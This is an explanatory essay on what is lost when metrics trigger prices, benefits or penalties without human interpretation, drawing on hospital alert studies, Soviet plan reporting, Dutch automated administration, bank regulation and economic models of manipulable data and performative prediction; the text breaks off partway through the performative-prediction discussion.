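# Automatic action on metrics and the loss of human interpretation

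## What changes when a number acts without a human decision

Automatic action on metrics means using a recorded number to set a price, allot a benefit or impose a penalty without a human deciding the individual case. For example, a speed camera's reading can lead straight to a fine. Institutions have more often given numbers to an official, a manager or a doctor, who then decided what to do. Removing that person saves time and money, but the numbers may have stayed useful partly because the people who read them made up for their flaws.

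### Metrics, proxies and drift

A metric is a number that an institution records and uses to judge a person, a case or a situation. Many metrics are proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure. For example, a call centre that does not want its agents to waste time cannot record wasted time directly, so it records the average length of each agent's calls. A proxy is rarely a complete match for what it stands in for. One practical reason, according to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, is that whoever builds a proxy has limited time and resources, and so has to leave out long-term outcomes and much else that matters.

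The link between call length and wasted time can also weaken over the years, which is called proxy drift. Agents may learn to cut off difficult callers, which is gaming because it changes the metric without changing what the metric stands for. Conditions may also change. If the company moves password resets to its website, the quick calls disappear and the average rises, though everybody works as before. The data may change too, as when a new phone system starts to count time on hold.

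Goodhart's law concerns drift caused by the use of a number. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when somebody relies on them for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (credited in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the harder people will try to corrupt it.

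Neither law mentions machines. People have a reason to game a number as soon as something depends on it, whether a clerk or a computer applies the consequence. Proxies can therefore drift without automatic action, but automatic action may change how much harm the drift does and how long it lasts.

### Four arrangements

A dashboard shows a metric to a person, who decides what, if anything, to do. A recommendation with free override proposes an action, which the person can decline without penalty. (An override is any human decision that departs from what the metric or algorithm recommends.) A default that is hard to override goes ahead unless somebody stops it, and stopping it takes time, a written justification or some risk to that person's job. Under an automatic trigger, a rule turns the metric into a price, allocation or sanction, with no human decision in the individual case. Engineers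 call this closed-loop actuation. It can be harmless, as with the e-mail spam filter that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses as its example of a fully automatic decision.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts autonomously. One level near the middle gives the user a limited time to veto an action before the system carries it out. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard advises designers to build systems that do no more than suggest a preferred action.

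The interpretive step varies along this scale. In this step, a person reads the metric, asks what it means in this case and chooses an action. Interpretive slack is the range of actions that person could take in response to the same number, including doing nothing. An organisation can still formally assign the decision to a person long after that person has almost no slack left.

The US company NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has a program called nH Predict that projects how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. The company called the program a guide. But according to *Denied by AI*, an investigative series by the health news outlet STAT, NaviHealth pressed its staff to keep almost exactly to the projections or face dismissal. Ars Technica, drawing on documents that STAT obtained, reported that the permitted deviation was 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. UnitedHealth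 told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide coverage. Patients claim otherwise, but their claims were still allegations in March 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dealt with a dispute over evidence in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). If the reported targets are right, case managers were already following the projections almost automatically, even though they still handled every file.

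People may also leave slack unused and rubber-stamp what a system prepares because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else. The FAA standard warns of automation bias, in which users accept an automated decision without cross-checking it or fail to notice that the automation has stopped working properly.

It is hard to say how many institutions use fully automatic triggers. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries found that 23% worked for firms with software to reward good performance and 14% for firms with software to sanction poor performance. The survey's definition covers both partial and full automation, so these figures include software that only recommends an action as well as software that triggers one.

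### What a person reading a number can do

The interpretive step is unusually easy to observe in hospitals, because their software logs both the alerts it shows and how staff respond. Most of these alerts are recommendations that staff can freely override.

A person who reads an alert can check the data behind it. The Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare ran an alert for patients who took the heart drug digoxin and had a low or missing potassium reading. The alert also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which meant that the blood sample had spoiled. Staff who knew the real result objected in the comment box that appears when someone dismisses an alert. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues traced the fault from these remarks. After the hospital group changed the rule, the alert went from firing 977 times a week to 474.

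A reader can add context that the metric leaves out. Another Partners alert called for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug. The rule did not exclude patients who used it as eye drops, which need no such tests. The missing fact was on file in this case, but often the missing context is soft information, which is relevant knowledge about a case that the metric does not record, such as a loan officer's impression of a borrower. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws a related contrast between front-line officials, who can reflect on a novel case as they decide it, and algorithms, which improve only later, from new data.

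A person reading a metric may also notice that it no longer means what it did. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from its score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The nurses were right that something had changed, but it is less clear whether the score had become inaccurate, since the remaining patients were sicker on average and the study did not measure accuracy.

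Sometimes only the people who receive an alert can explain a change in its metrics. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that executives' dashboards did not show why overrides rose and that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews suggested that overrides rose because of the new masking policy and because bedside nurses thought that policing isolation rules was not their job.

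When a person decides what to do about a number, they can also soften the action or withhold it. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a screen for a healthy two-month-old boy recommended mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. A doctor could ignore that list without any training in statistics. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the upgrade caused about 860,000 surplus alerts across the hospital. If the software had placed orders instead of showing reminders, staff would have had to find and cancel them. The power to withhold action also matters when the number is accurate. A manager may accept that an employee was late four times and still choose a conversation over a penalty.

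Lastly, a reader can report the fault to whoever set the rule. Wright and colleagues surveyed a small, unrepresentative sample of 29 chief medical information officers and found that 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports and only 9 from ongoing testing.

Human review does not guarantee a good decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally poor at judging algorithmic output and at knowing when to depart from it, and that their discretion can introduce new bias. A supervisor who has the discretion to excuse an unlucky agent can also use it to favor a friend.

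### Case errors and drift

A case error is a wrong result for one person from a measure that may be sound overall, while drift is a change in what the measure means across many cases. A doctor who dismisses a wrong alert has dealt with the case error, but the drift that caused it continues until somebody connects that dismissal with others like it.

People who read alerts are also more likely to notice surplus alerts than missing ones. At Brigham and Women's, many users complained at once about the surplus alerts. A different alert, which prompted an annual thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone, failed unnoticed. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alerts declined gradually as new patients took their place. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February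 2013, when they demonstrated the system and the alert did not appear. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts had gone missing. An alert for lead screening in two-year-olds failed for 850 days, with roughly 177,000 missing alerts. The number of patients was much smaller, because one patient can set off the same alert many times. Thousands of competent people worked with these systems every day, but they could judge only the alerts that appeared.

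### The same drift on a dashboard and under a trigger

Suppose the call centre has 400 agents and treats an average call above eight minutes as a sign of wasted time. In a normal week, 20 agents exceed the limit. Fifteen of them waste time, and five had difficult callers. Then the company moves password resets, which were short calls, to its website. Averages rise, and 120 agents exceed the limit. Nobody is working worse, so 15 of them still waste time and the other 105 are over the limit through no fault of their own.

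With a dashboard, the supervisor sees 120 names instead of the usual 20. The supervisor spends a morning on the drift, listening to a few calls and asking head office to raise the limit, and penalises nobody that week.

Suppose payroll software deducts $50 a week from every agent over the limit. Before the change, it wrongly deducted $250 a week. After the change, it wrongly deducts 105 × $50 = $5,250 a week, or $42,000 if nobody corrects the rule for eight weeks.

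Requiring human approval can work out nearly as badly as automatic deduction when the supervisor has little room to override the default. If the supervisor must approve the deductions and may excuse no more than 5% of the agents over the limit, that is six people. Even if all six are blameless, another 99 blameless agents still lose $4,950 a week between them, which is only $300 less than blameless agents would lose under automatic deduction.

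The example favours the dashboard because it assumes a supervisor who checks it, understands it and can act, and because the drift makes the list of names longer. If agents had learned to cut off difficult callers, the list would have shrunk, and the supervisor might have seen this as good news. Like the missing thyroid alerts, that drift could go unnoticed for years, even with a dashboard.

The total harm from drift is roughly the number of wrong actions per week, times the harm of each, times the number of weeks until someone corrects the rule. Speed and volume raise the number of wrong actions. Volume is also one reason institutions stop having a person check each case. At five minutes a case, 120 names take ten hours to check, and 12,000 names take a thousand hours.

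How quickly a fault is corrected depends partly on whether anyone records doubts. The comments that exposed the faulty Partners alerts were such a record, but staff there did not routinely read them, and a student researcher found them by chance. Of the 282 alert rules active in the study period, 120 had at least ten comments. Aaron and colleagues found that 75 of those 120, or 27% of all active rules, were broken or needed improvement. They counted a rule as broken if it fired against its stated logic even once. Staff had been noticing errors in individual cases and writing them down, but the underlying faults persisted because the comments did not reach anyone who could fix the rules.

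When a trigger is automatic, no one is present to write such comments. Doubts have to come from the people the rule affects, each of whom knows one case and may not know how the rule works. They often also bear the burden of proof. As Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* points out, the owner of a car caught by a speed camera is presumed guilty until they name another driver, and welfare recipients under Australia's automated Robodebt scheme similarly had to disprove debts.

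### Three claims to test

The worry about automatic triggers combines three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

1. The interpretive step did restrain drift. If so, proxies should have stayed closer to what they stood for, or institutions should have corrected them sooner, where people read the numbers and had slack to act. Showing that readers fix individual cases is not enough.

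2. It was the main restraint. Audits, appeals, competition, and regular revision of the metric can also limit drift. It was not a clinician's complaint that exposed the lead-screening fault at Brigham and Women's but a set of graphs, which Wright and colleagues had drawn to show how often each of 201 alerts fired. Yet such graphs would miss a rule that had been wrong from its first day and fired at a steady rate, which staff comments can reveal.

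3. Other restraints do not replace it when it goes. An institution that removes the reader may add statistical monitoring, a complaints channel or an outside audit, and these might work as well or better. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said that their firms had at least one safeguard of this general kind for management software. The OECD adds that how well such measures work still needs research. The claim would fail if, after automation, institutions found and corrected drift at least as quickly as before.

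## How numbers were kept in check before automation

Most of the evidence that people kept bad measures in check comes from offices and factories where computers did not yet decide cases. Researchers who watched officials at work, interviewed former managers or searched archives found that people constantly bent rules and altered figures. They did this sometimes to correct bad results and sometimes to benefit themselves, but it rarely improved the measure for the next case.

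### Officials who worked around the rules

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he drew on observations of such services and other researchers' studies to argue that the routines these workers invent to cope with their caseloads effectively become public policy. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky attributed this discretion more to the dilemmas of the job than to the workers' own values.

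At US Veterans Administration hospitals, for example, a rule barred doctors from treating outpatients. An exception called pre-bedcare covered patients who needed something like a blood test before a planned admission. Yet the hospitals admitted very few patients from their pre-bedcare lists. Lipsky inferred that doctors were listing people who needed treatment but not a bed. Later figures support this. When the Veterans Administration began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's pre-bedcare list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme.

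New York District Attorney Richard Kuh did something similar with a drug law. The state had introduced severe mandatory sentences to deter major dealers, but the law also caught addicts who occasionally sold a dose of the methadone they took as treatment. Their minimum sentence was life imprisonment. Kuh considered this too harsh and charged them with lesser crimes.

In both cases, someone with a little leeway prevented a bad result but made the records less accurate. The pre-bedcare lists counted patients whom nobody expected to admit, and the charges understated what the defendants had done. An administrator who relied on those records would have had less reason to change the rule. Quiet corrections like these can therefore leave a bad rule in place, much as the doctors and nurses who dismissed faulty alerts left the faults uncorrected.

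Staff can also use slack to defeat a rule they simply dislike. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted the "1-2-3 rule". Staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and those who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees wanted to keep the better projects for their traditional clients, who were elderly, poor and white. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and found their files while others stayed lost. Project managers failed to report vacancies, and the integration plan did not work.

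The same workers also produce the numbers their employers use to judge them, so a person who interprets one metric sensibly may be gaming another. According to Lipsky, police officers could meet a traffic ticket quota in a day and lower the serious crime figures by recording burglaries as larcenies. When an employment agency began judging its counsellors by how many clients they placed in jobs, the counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place.

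### Soviet managers and the plan

Soviet factories offer a harder test, because so much depended on one number, the output quota, called the plan. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, described how directors coped with it. According to a review of his later book, *Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, Berliner drew on former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. Directors gained or lost their bonuses almost automatically. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites Berliner's finding that a director whose factory fell one percentage point short in a month lost a bonus of 20% to 50% of basic salary.

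The managers Berliner described hoarded labour and materials, rushed production at the end of the month and favoured goods that were easy to make over goods that customers needed. They sent out agents to obtain scarce supplies through personal connections. They also "prolonged the day" by counting some of next month's output towards this month's plan. One respondent said that inventing output altogether was "a great crime and was rarely risked".

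Some of this made up for the planners' mistakes. A director who found steel through a friend kept the factory running when the official supply failed. But this did not make the plan figure a better guide to useful production, because it still included goods that nobody wanted and output borrowed from the following month.

Managers also withheld penalties. In 1940 the Soviet government made absenteeism and leaving a job without permission crimes. Filtzer's *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system* describes how managers protected workers from dismissal or prosecution when production required it, until doing so endangered the managers themselves. They considered what an absence meant for the factory and not only that it had been recorded, though they did so more to maintain output than to spare the workers.

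Ministry and party officials read the plan figures and could have questioned them, but they needed to report success too. Harrison finds that superiors were often willing accomplices in false reporting. Even honest superiors could not easily tell whether a manager had broken a rule for the good of the factory or for personal gain. People who read a metric are unlikely to stop it from drifting if their own careers depend on it looking good.

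Emigrants' accounts are limited as evidence because many emigrants knew of events only second hand. Harrison therefore assembled cases from Soviet archives: 59 summaries of criminal cases from 1946–47 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators considered substantiated between 1943 and 1962. These records confirm that false accounting commonly involved conspiracy, but they cannot show how much of it went undetected.

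### From front-line staff to system designers

When computers took over individual decisions, someone still had to interpret the rules. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift through two Dutch cases, student grants and traffic fines.

Until the mid-1960s, Dutch officials based each grant on the student's circumstances. If the parents were shopkeepers without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Officials knew most of the students and sometimes telephoned them, or their dean, to ask how they were doing. This soft information could correct a misleading income figure. Judging cases individually also allowed prejudice to affect decisions. Officials decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the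 student did not need a grant.

The first computers only stored data and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and officials' discretion shrank with each round of automation. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student formally objected.

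Traffic enforcement changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, cameras recorded most speeding and a central agency sent fixed fines. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have paid less, but the new law did not permit that reduction.

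Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems. Designers chose how to define vague terms and turn legislation into decision trees, and each choice applied to everybody. A designer's mistake could therefore affect every student in the same position, where a clerk's might affect one, but a single repair to the software also corrects all later cases.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year. But later studies reviewed in the paper found that inspectors still behaved strategically to protect their freedom of judgement, and that staff elsewhere kept some room for interpretation that managers could no longer see.

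Neither Dutch case shows that people matched grants to need, or fines to dangerous driving, better than automated systems did. Bovens and Zouridis even cite research on similar agencies where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. On that evidence, a half-automated office may do worse than a traditional or fully automated one.

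### Laws that assumed loose enforcement

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that automation can change what a law does even when every measurement is correct. Enforcing a law used to take time and money, so legislators could expect the police to miss most offences and let many others go, and they wrote rules and penalties accordingly. Cameras and software cut the cost of each case to almost nothing. An agency that then enforces the old rule every time imposes a much harsher law than the legislature intended. The group had earlier estimated that a typical driver could collect more than 500 speeding tickets in an hour's commute.

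Suppose speeding carries a $200 fine and one offence in a hundred leads to a ticket, so an offence costs $2 on average. If cameras catch every offence, the average rises to $200, although the law has not changed.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human involvement and inefficiency at another. If cameras detect the offences, for example, a person should review them. In Modesto, California, the police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each day checking about 40 possible red-light violations and rejected roughly 20% of the camera company's cases. He dismissed a case if the photograph was poor, if a large vehicle blocked the view of the line or if the violation was a very close call. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer witnessed the offence and issued the ticket in person.

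The argument has a gap because Hartzog and colleagues infer what legislators assumed from how enforcement used to work, not from records of what legislators intended. Loose enforcement is also different from interpretation. Silva interpreted evidence, but most speeding drivers used to escape because no officer saw them. A legislature could restore the old average cost of speeding without having a person interpret each case by cutting the $200 fine to $2, or it could raise the speed at which the camera issues a ticket. The argument does give a good reason to revise a law before automating its enforcement, which agencies may fail to do.

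### Why outsiders wanted numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, had to show that the benefits of its projects exceeded their costs. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its figures, the Corps made its methods of calculation more uniform. British actuaries in the 1850s, whose position was more secure, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an expert's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

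On Porter's account, the numbers were meant largely to leave little room for judgement. The outsiders had reason to be suspicious. Black families applying for housing in Boston would have gained from a rule that staff could not bend. Hartzog and colleagues defend police discretion but acknowledge that officers may single out drivers because of race.

US bank supervision in the 1980s is an example of discretion that failed. A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Supervisors had the numbers, the expertise and wide discretion over when to act, but they let many banks and savings institutions with little capital stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many did not, and the delay made their eventual failure more expensive.

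Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories, chiefly by their capital ratios. A bank in the undercapitalised category must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on its growth. If tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets or less, the regulator must generally place the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. This requirement is hard to override but not fully automatic, because regulators can choose another course if they justify it.

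More than 300 US banks failed between 2007 and 2010, during the financial crisis. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of their assets, banks that went through the process before failing caused losses similar to those of failed banks that did not. Regulators told the auditors that the system had still made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital.

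The main weakness was that capital ratios react late. A bank with $100 million in assets and $8 million in capital has a ratio of 8%. If borrowers stop paying but the bank has not yet recorded any loss, the ratio stays at 8%. Once the bank writes off $7 million, it has $1 million of capital against $93 million of assets, or about 1.1%, so a single accounting entry has moved it from apparently healthy to critical. Bankers and examiners still had to judge when a loan had gone bad, so some of the discretion that Congress removed from the penalty remained in the ratio that triggered it.

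More discretion would not necessarily have helped. The Government Accountability Office found that supervisors had identified problems at many banks well before they failed, but had been inconsistent about whether and when they acted. Banking is therefore evidence that an informed reader is not enough to keep a metric in check, though it also gives little support to relying on a mandatory response alone.

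### The rival restraints

At least six things besides front-line staff could have kept these measures in check: appeals within the agency, courts, audits, revision of the measure, competition and the press. In the histories above, front-line staff mostly corrected individual cases, while changes to the rules themselves usually came from elsewhere.

In one of the Dutch systems, an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses, which they had built into the software. The decision affected the rule and not just one student's payment. Such results may be unusual. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, notes that individual challenges to benefits decisions do little to fix systemic problems, and that US courts largely decline to review an agency's choice of whom to pursue.

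It is hard to tell whether Dutch courts did more than Dutch officials to keep numbers in check, because the two were strong at different times. Zouridis and colleagues write that until the end of the 1980s the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs and no extensive audit systems. Officials had the most discretion when these other restraints were weakest. If grants in that period matched need reasonably well, officials may deserve the credit, but nobody measured how well grants matched need.

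Complaints also led to revision. By the mid-1990s, Dutch students were complaining in large numbers about the automated grants agency, its staff were unhappy and its managers had concluded that it had lost sight of the students. A reorganisation followed around 1996. But revision can become harder as systems age. In the child benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, even technical experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Staff could not delete some erroneous codes and could only add notes marking them as wrong.

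*Economic Crime and Punishment* lists the party, military inspectors and the state planning agency among those that monitored whether Soviet factories met the plan. Yet in the twenty years to 1962, the party's control commission investigated only 101 complaints of false plan reporting. By the late 1950s it was taking up about 1,000 complaints of all kinds each year. Harrison says so few people came forward because the authorities praised whistleblowers in principle but failed to protect them from the managers they had accused.

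Competition did little to keep numbers in check in any of these settings. A Soviet buyer knew at once when a supplier had reported goods that never arrived, but the buyer could rarely go elsewhere and had its own plan to meet, so it often colluded with the supplier. Clients of public agencies were in a weak position too. Lipsky describes US experiments that gave parents vouchers to choose among schools. Parents seldom switched because they had no good way to tell which school performed better, though they did use the vouchers to choose where schools offered distinct programmes.

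A meat fraud in the Soviet province of Riazan became a national scandal, but none of these restraints had exposed it. In 1959 Riazan led a national campaign to raise meat production, and its party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised extraordinary increases. Officials slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted future deliveries as already made, and counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. Larionov's superiors accepted the reports, and the censored press could not expose them. The deception collapsed in January 1961, after the promised meat failed to reach people's tables.

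## What formal models say about acting on a metric

Unlike the histories above, a formal model can isolate the effect of human judgment, because its builder decides what changes and what stays the same. But its conclusion depends on its assumptions. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which an official who interprets a number does better than a rule, and others in which the rule does better. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what the official knows besides the number and how people behave once they expect somebody to act on it.

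### A price that anticipates the rescue

Many economists have urged bank regulators to watch the market prices of banks' shares and debt, which pool the knowledge of many traders. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) identified a difficulty with this advice. Traders look ahead, so a price reflects both the bank's condition and what traders expect the regulator to do about it.

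Suppose traders know a bank's fundamentals, meaning what it would be worth if the regulator left it alone, but the official in charge does not. The official wants to rescue any bank with fundamentals below 50, and a rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. If traders expect the official to get every case right, prices look like this:

| Fundamentals | Rescue expected | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | yes | 45 |
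| 40 | yes | 60 |
| 49 | yes | 69 |
| 51 | no | 51 |
| 60 | no | 60 |
| 75 | no | 75 |

A bank priced at 45 must have fundamentals of 25. But a bank priced at 60 could be sound, with fundamentals of 60, or weak, with fundamentals of 40 and an expected rescue. Every price between 50 and 70 is ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose the official also has a separate estimate of the fundamentals, perhaps from an inspection, that is always off by less than 10. The estimate falls between 30 and 50 for the weak bank, and between 50 and 70 for the sound one. An estimate of 47 alone would not be enough, because the fundamentals could be anywhere between 37 and 57. But if the price is 60, the official can combine the two and infer that the fundamentals are 40 and the bank needs a rescue. If the estimate could be off by 15, a reading of 50 would fit both banks, and the official could not tell which one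 it was. In general, the largest possible error has to be less than half the effect of the rescue.

A rule that uses only the price cannot make this distinction. Suppose the law requires a rescue whenever the price is below 50 and forbids one otherwise. If the bank with fundamentals of 40 trades at 40, the law triggers a rescue, which makes the bank worth 60. If it trades at 60, there is no rescue and the bank is worth 40, so neither price can last.

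The rule can escape this contradiction by making the rescue a matter of chance. Suppose the probability of a rescue falls steadily from 100% at a price of 49 to zero at a price of 51. The bank then trades at 50, which is its value of 40 without a rescue plus an even chance of gaining 20. The price is now consistent with the rule, but a bank that needs help gets it only half the time, and similar banks also depend on chance, with better or worse odds. Bond and colleagues prove that any rule tied to a single price must depart from the right action over a range of fundamentals at least as wide as the effect of the rescue, here 20.

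If the official's estimate is only just precise enough, the model also allows an outcome in which the official rescues too many banks. Traders expect the official to be unsure about a bank slightly above 50, so they price in some chance of a rescue. The bank's share price then matches that of a weaker bank not far below it. This makes the official unsure, as traders expected, and the official sometimes rescues the stronger bank. When the official's estimate is poor, the model has no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading. A binding rule avoids the breakdown, but they say it is hard to tell whether the rule or the breakdown does more harm.

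The ambiguity also disappears if the action lowers the bank's value. Suppose the regulator closes banks with fundamentals below 50 and closure costs 20. A bank at 49 then trades at 29 and a bank at 51 trades at 51. Banks with different fundamentals never share a price, so an official could act correctly on the price alone.

Bond and colleagues show that the second source of information can be a market instead of a person. Trading in a security that pays out if the regulator intervenes would also solve the problem, because the official could infer from its price how likely traders think intervention is, and work back from there to the fundamentals. The model therefore supports checking a number against something independent, such as an inspector, or what might be a second instrument.

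### Relying less on the price

Even a well-informed official can give the price too much weight. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models traders who each have only a rough private estimate of the fundamentals. The price becomes informative only if they trade on those estimates. They dislike risk, so they trade less when the outcome is uncertain.

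When a government bases its support for weak firms on its own inspections, it removes some of the risk of betting on them, because a firm that turns out worse than its price suggests will tend to get more help. Traders then bet more heavily, which makes the price more informative. If the government relies only on the price, this protection disappears, because traders can already see the price and it contains no information about what they might have got wrong.

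The government therefore does better if it commits in advance to give its own information somewhat more weight, and the price somewhat less, than would seem best at the time of the decision. A small departure from the best weight reduces accuracy very little, but it makes the price more informative. The government should never ignore the price completely, because then it would gain nothing from this improvement. The paper suggests that the government could keep its commitment by appointing an official who is overconfident about their own information. The published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015), still concludes that governments should in some cases commit to limit their reliance on market prices.

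This result holds for moderate support. In simulations, it held at least until the government was covering 30 cents of every dollar of estimated shortfall. The result reverses when the government's action helps good firms and hurts bad ones, as when it shuts weak banks. Then the government's private judgment adds to traders' risk, and there is a case for clear rules based on the price. Both models of bank supervision give the official's own information its largest role in rescues and its smallest in closures.

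The two models differ on the effects of openness. In the first, an official who publishes their estimate before trading makes prices easier to interpret. In the second, publication discourages traders from betting on their own knowledge, at least when support is moderate. Siemroth found that policymakers with a large effect on asset values should publish first, but that secrecy can be better in other cases.

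### Data that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study people who change the number itself. One of their applications is a college that awards scholarships by test score. The college wants each award to match how well prepared the student is, students want larger awards, and some students have better access to coaching than others. In the model,

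score = preparation + m × β × gaming ability

where β is the weight the college gives the score and m is how easily students can raise it. If the score counts for nothing, nobody games it and it reveals preparation exactly. The more it counts, the more the differences between students reflect coaching. If everyone gamed to the same extent, the college could subtract a constant from every score, so the damage comes from the differences in gaming ability.

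In the paper's numerical example, m is 1, and preparation and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. The paper's formulas then give the following results, with the error measured so that equal awards for everybody score 1:

| Policy | Weight on the score (β) | Share of score differences due to preparation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody will game it | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
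| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

A college that studies scores from before they affected awards will give them a weight of 1. Students then game the scores, and even after the college corrects for average gaming, the awards are no more accurate than if every student had received the same amount. If the college keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, the weight settles at 0.68, which is higher than the best weight of 0.59.

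At a weight of 0.59, students gain less from coaching, and the scores become so informative that anyone looking at them afterwards would want to raise the weight to 0.74. Raising it would make the scores less informative, because the next students would expect the higher weight and game more. An admissions officer who reads every file afresh and draws the best inference from it will use the higher weight every time. Binding the officer to a weight that looks too low once the scores are in gives a more accurate result, so here a well-made rule does better than a capable person who is free to interpret the scores.

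But the college must be able to commit. With many competing colleges, one that underuses the scores loses good students to the others, and Frankel and Kartik expect the market to drift back to 0.68. The result can also reverse if the college values what gaming reveals, since a student who is good at studying for tests may also do well in later courses. In the example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college values, the college should give scores more than the settled weight. The same may be true if the college values harder studying in itself.

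The officer in this model also knows only a student's score. Real admissions officers may have soft information, such as a teacher's account of how a student works. The model gives a reason not to let officers decide afresh how much the score should count, but it does not address whether they should be able to add evidence that coaching cannot improve.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

Retraining, the repeated re-estimation of a model on new data, is an obvious candidate to replace a human reader because it updates a rule without anyone having to notice that the rule has gone wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when retraining succeeds. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

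Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between stable and optimal models. Each model, once in use, produces its own data. A stable model is the best predictor of the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would produce. The two can differ, as the college's weights of 0.68 and 0.59 did.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. An observed feature, X, is +1 or −1, and the forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times its previous value. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which is the stable model. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. Its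 error is lower because a forecast further from ½ pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. A lender that pursued accuracy in this way could prefer interest rates that made its predictions of default come true, so even the optimal model may not be what an institution should want.

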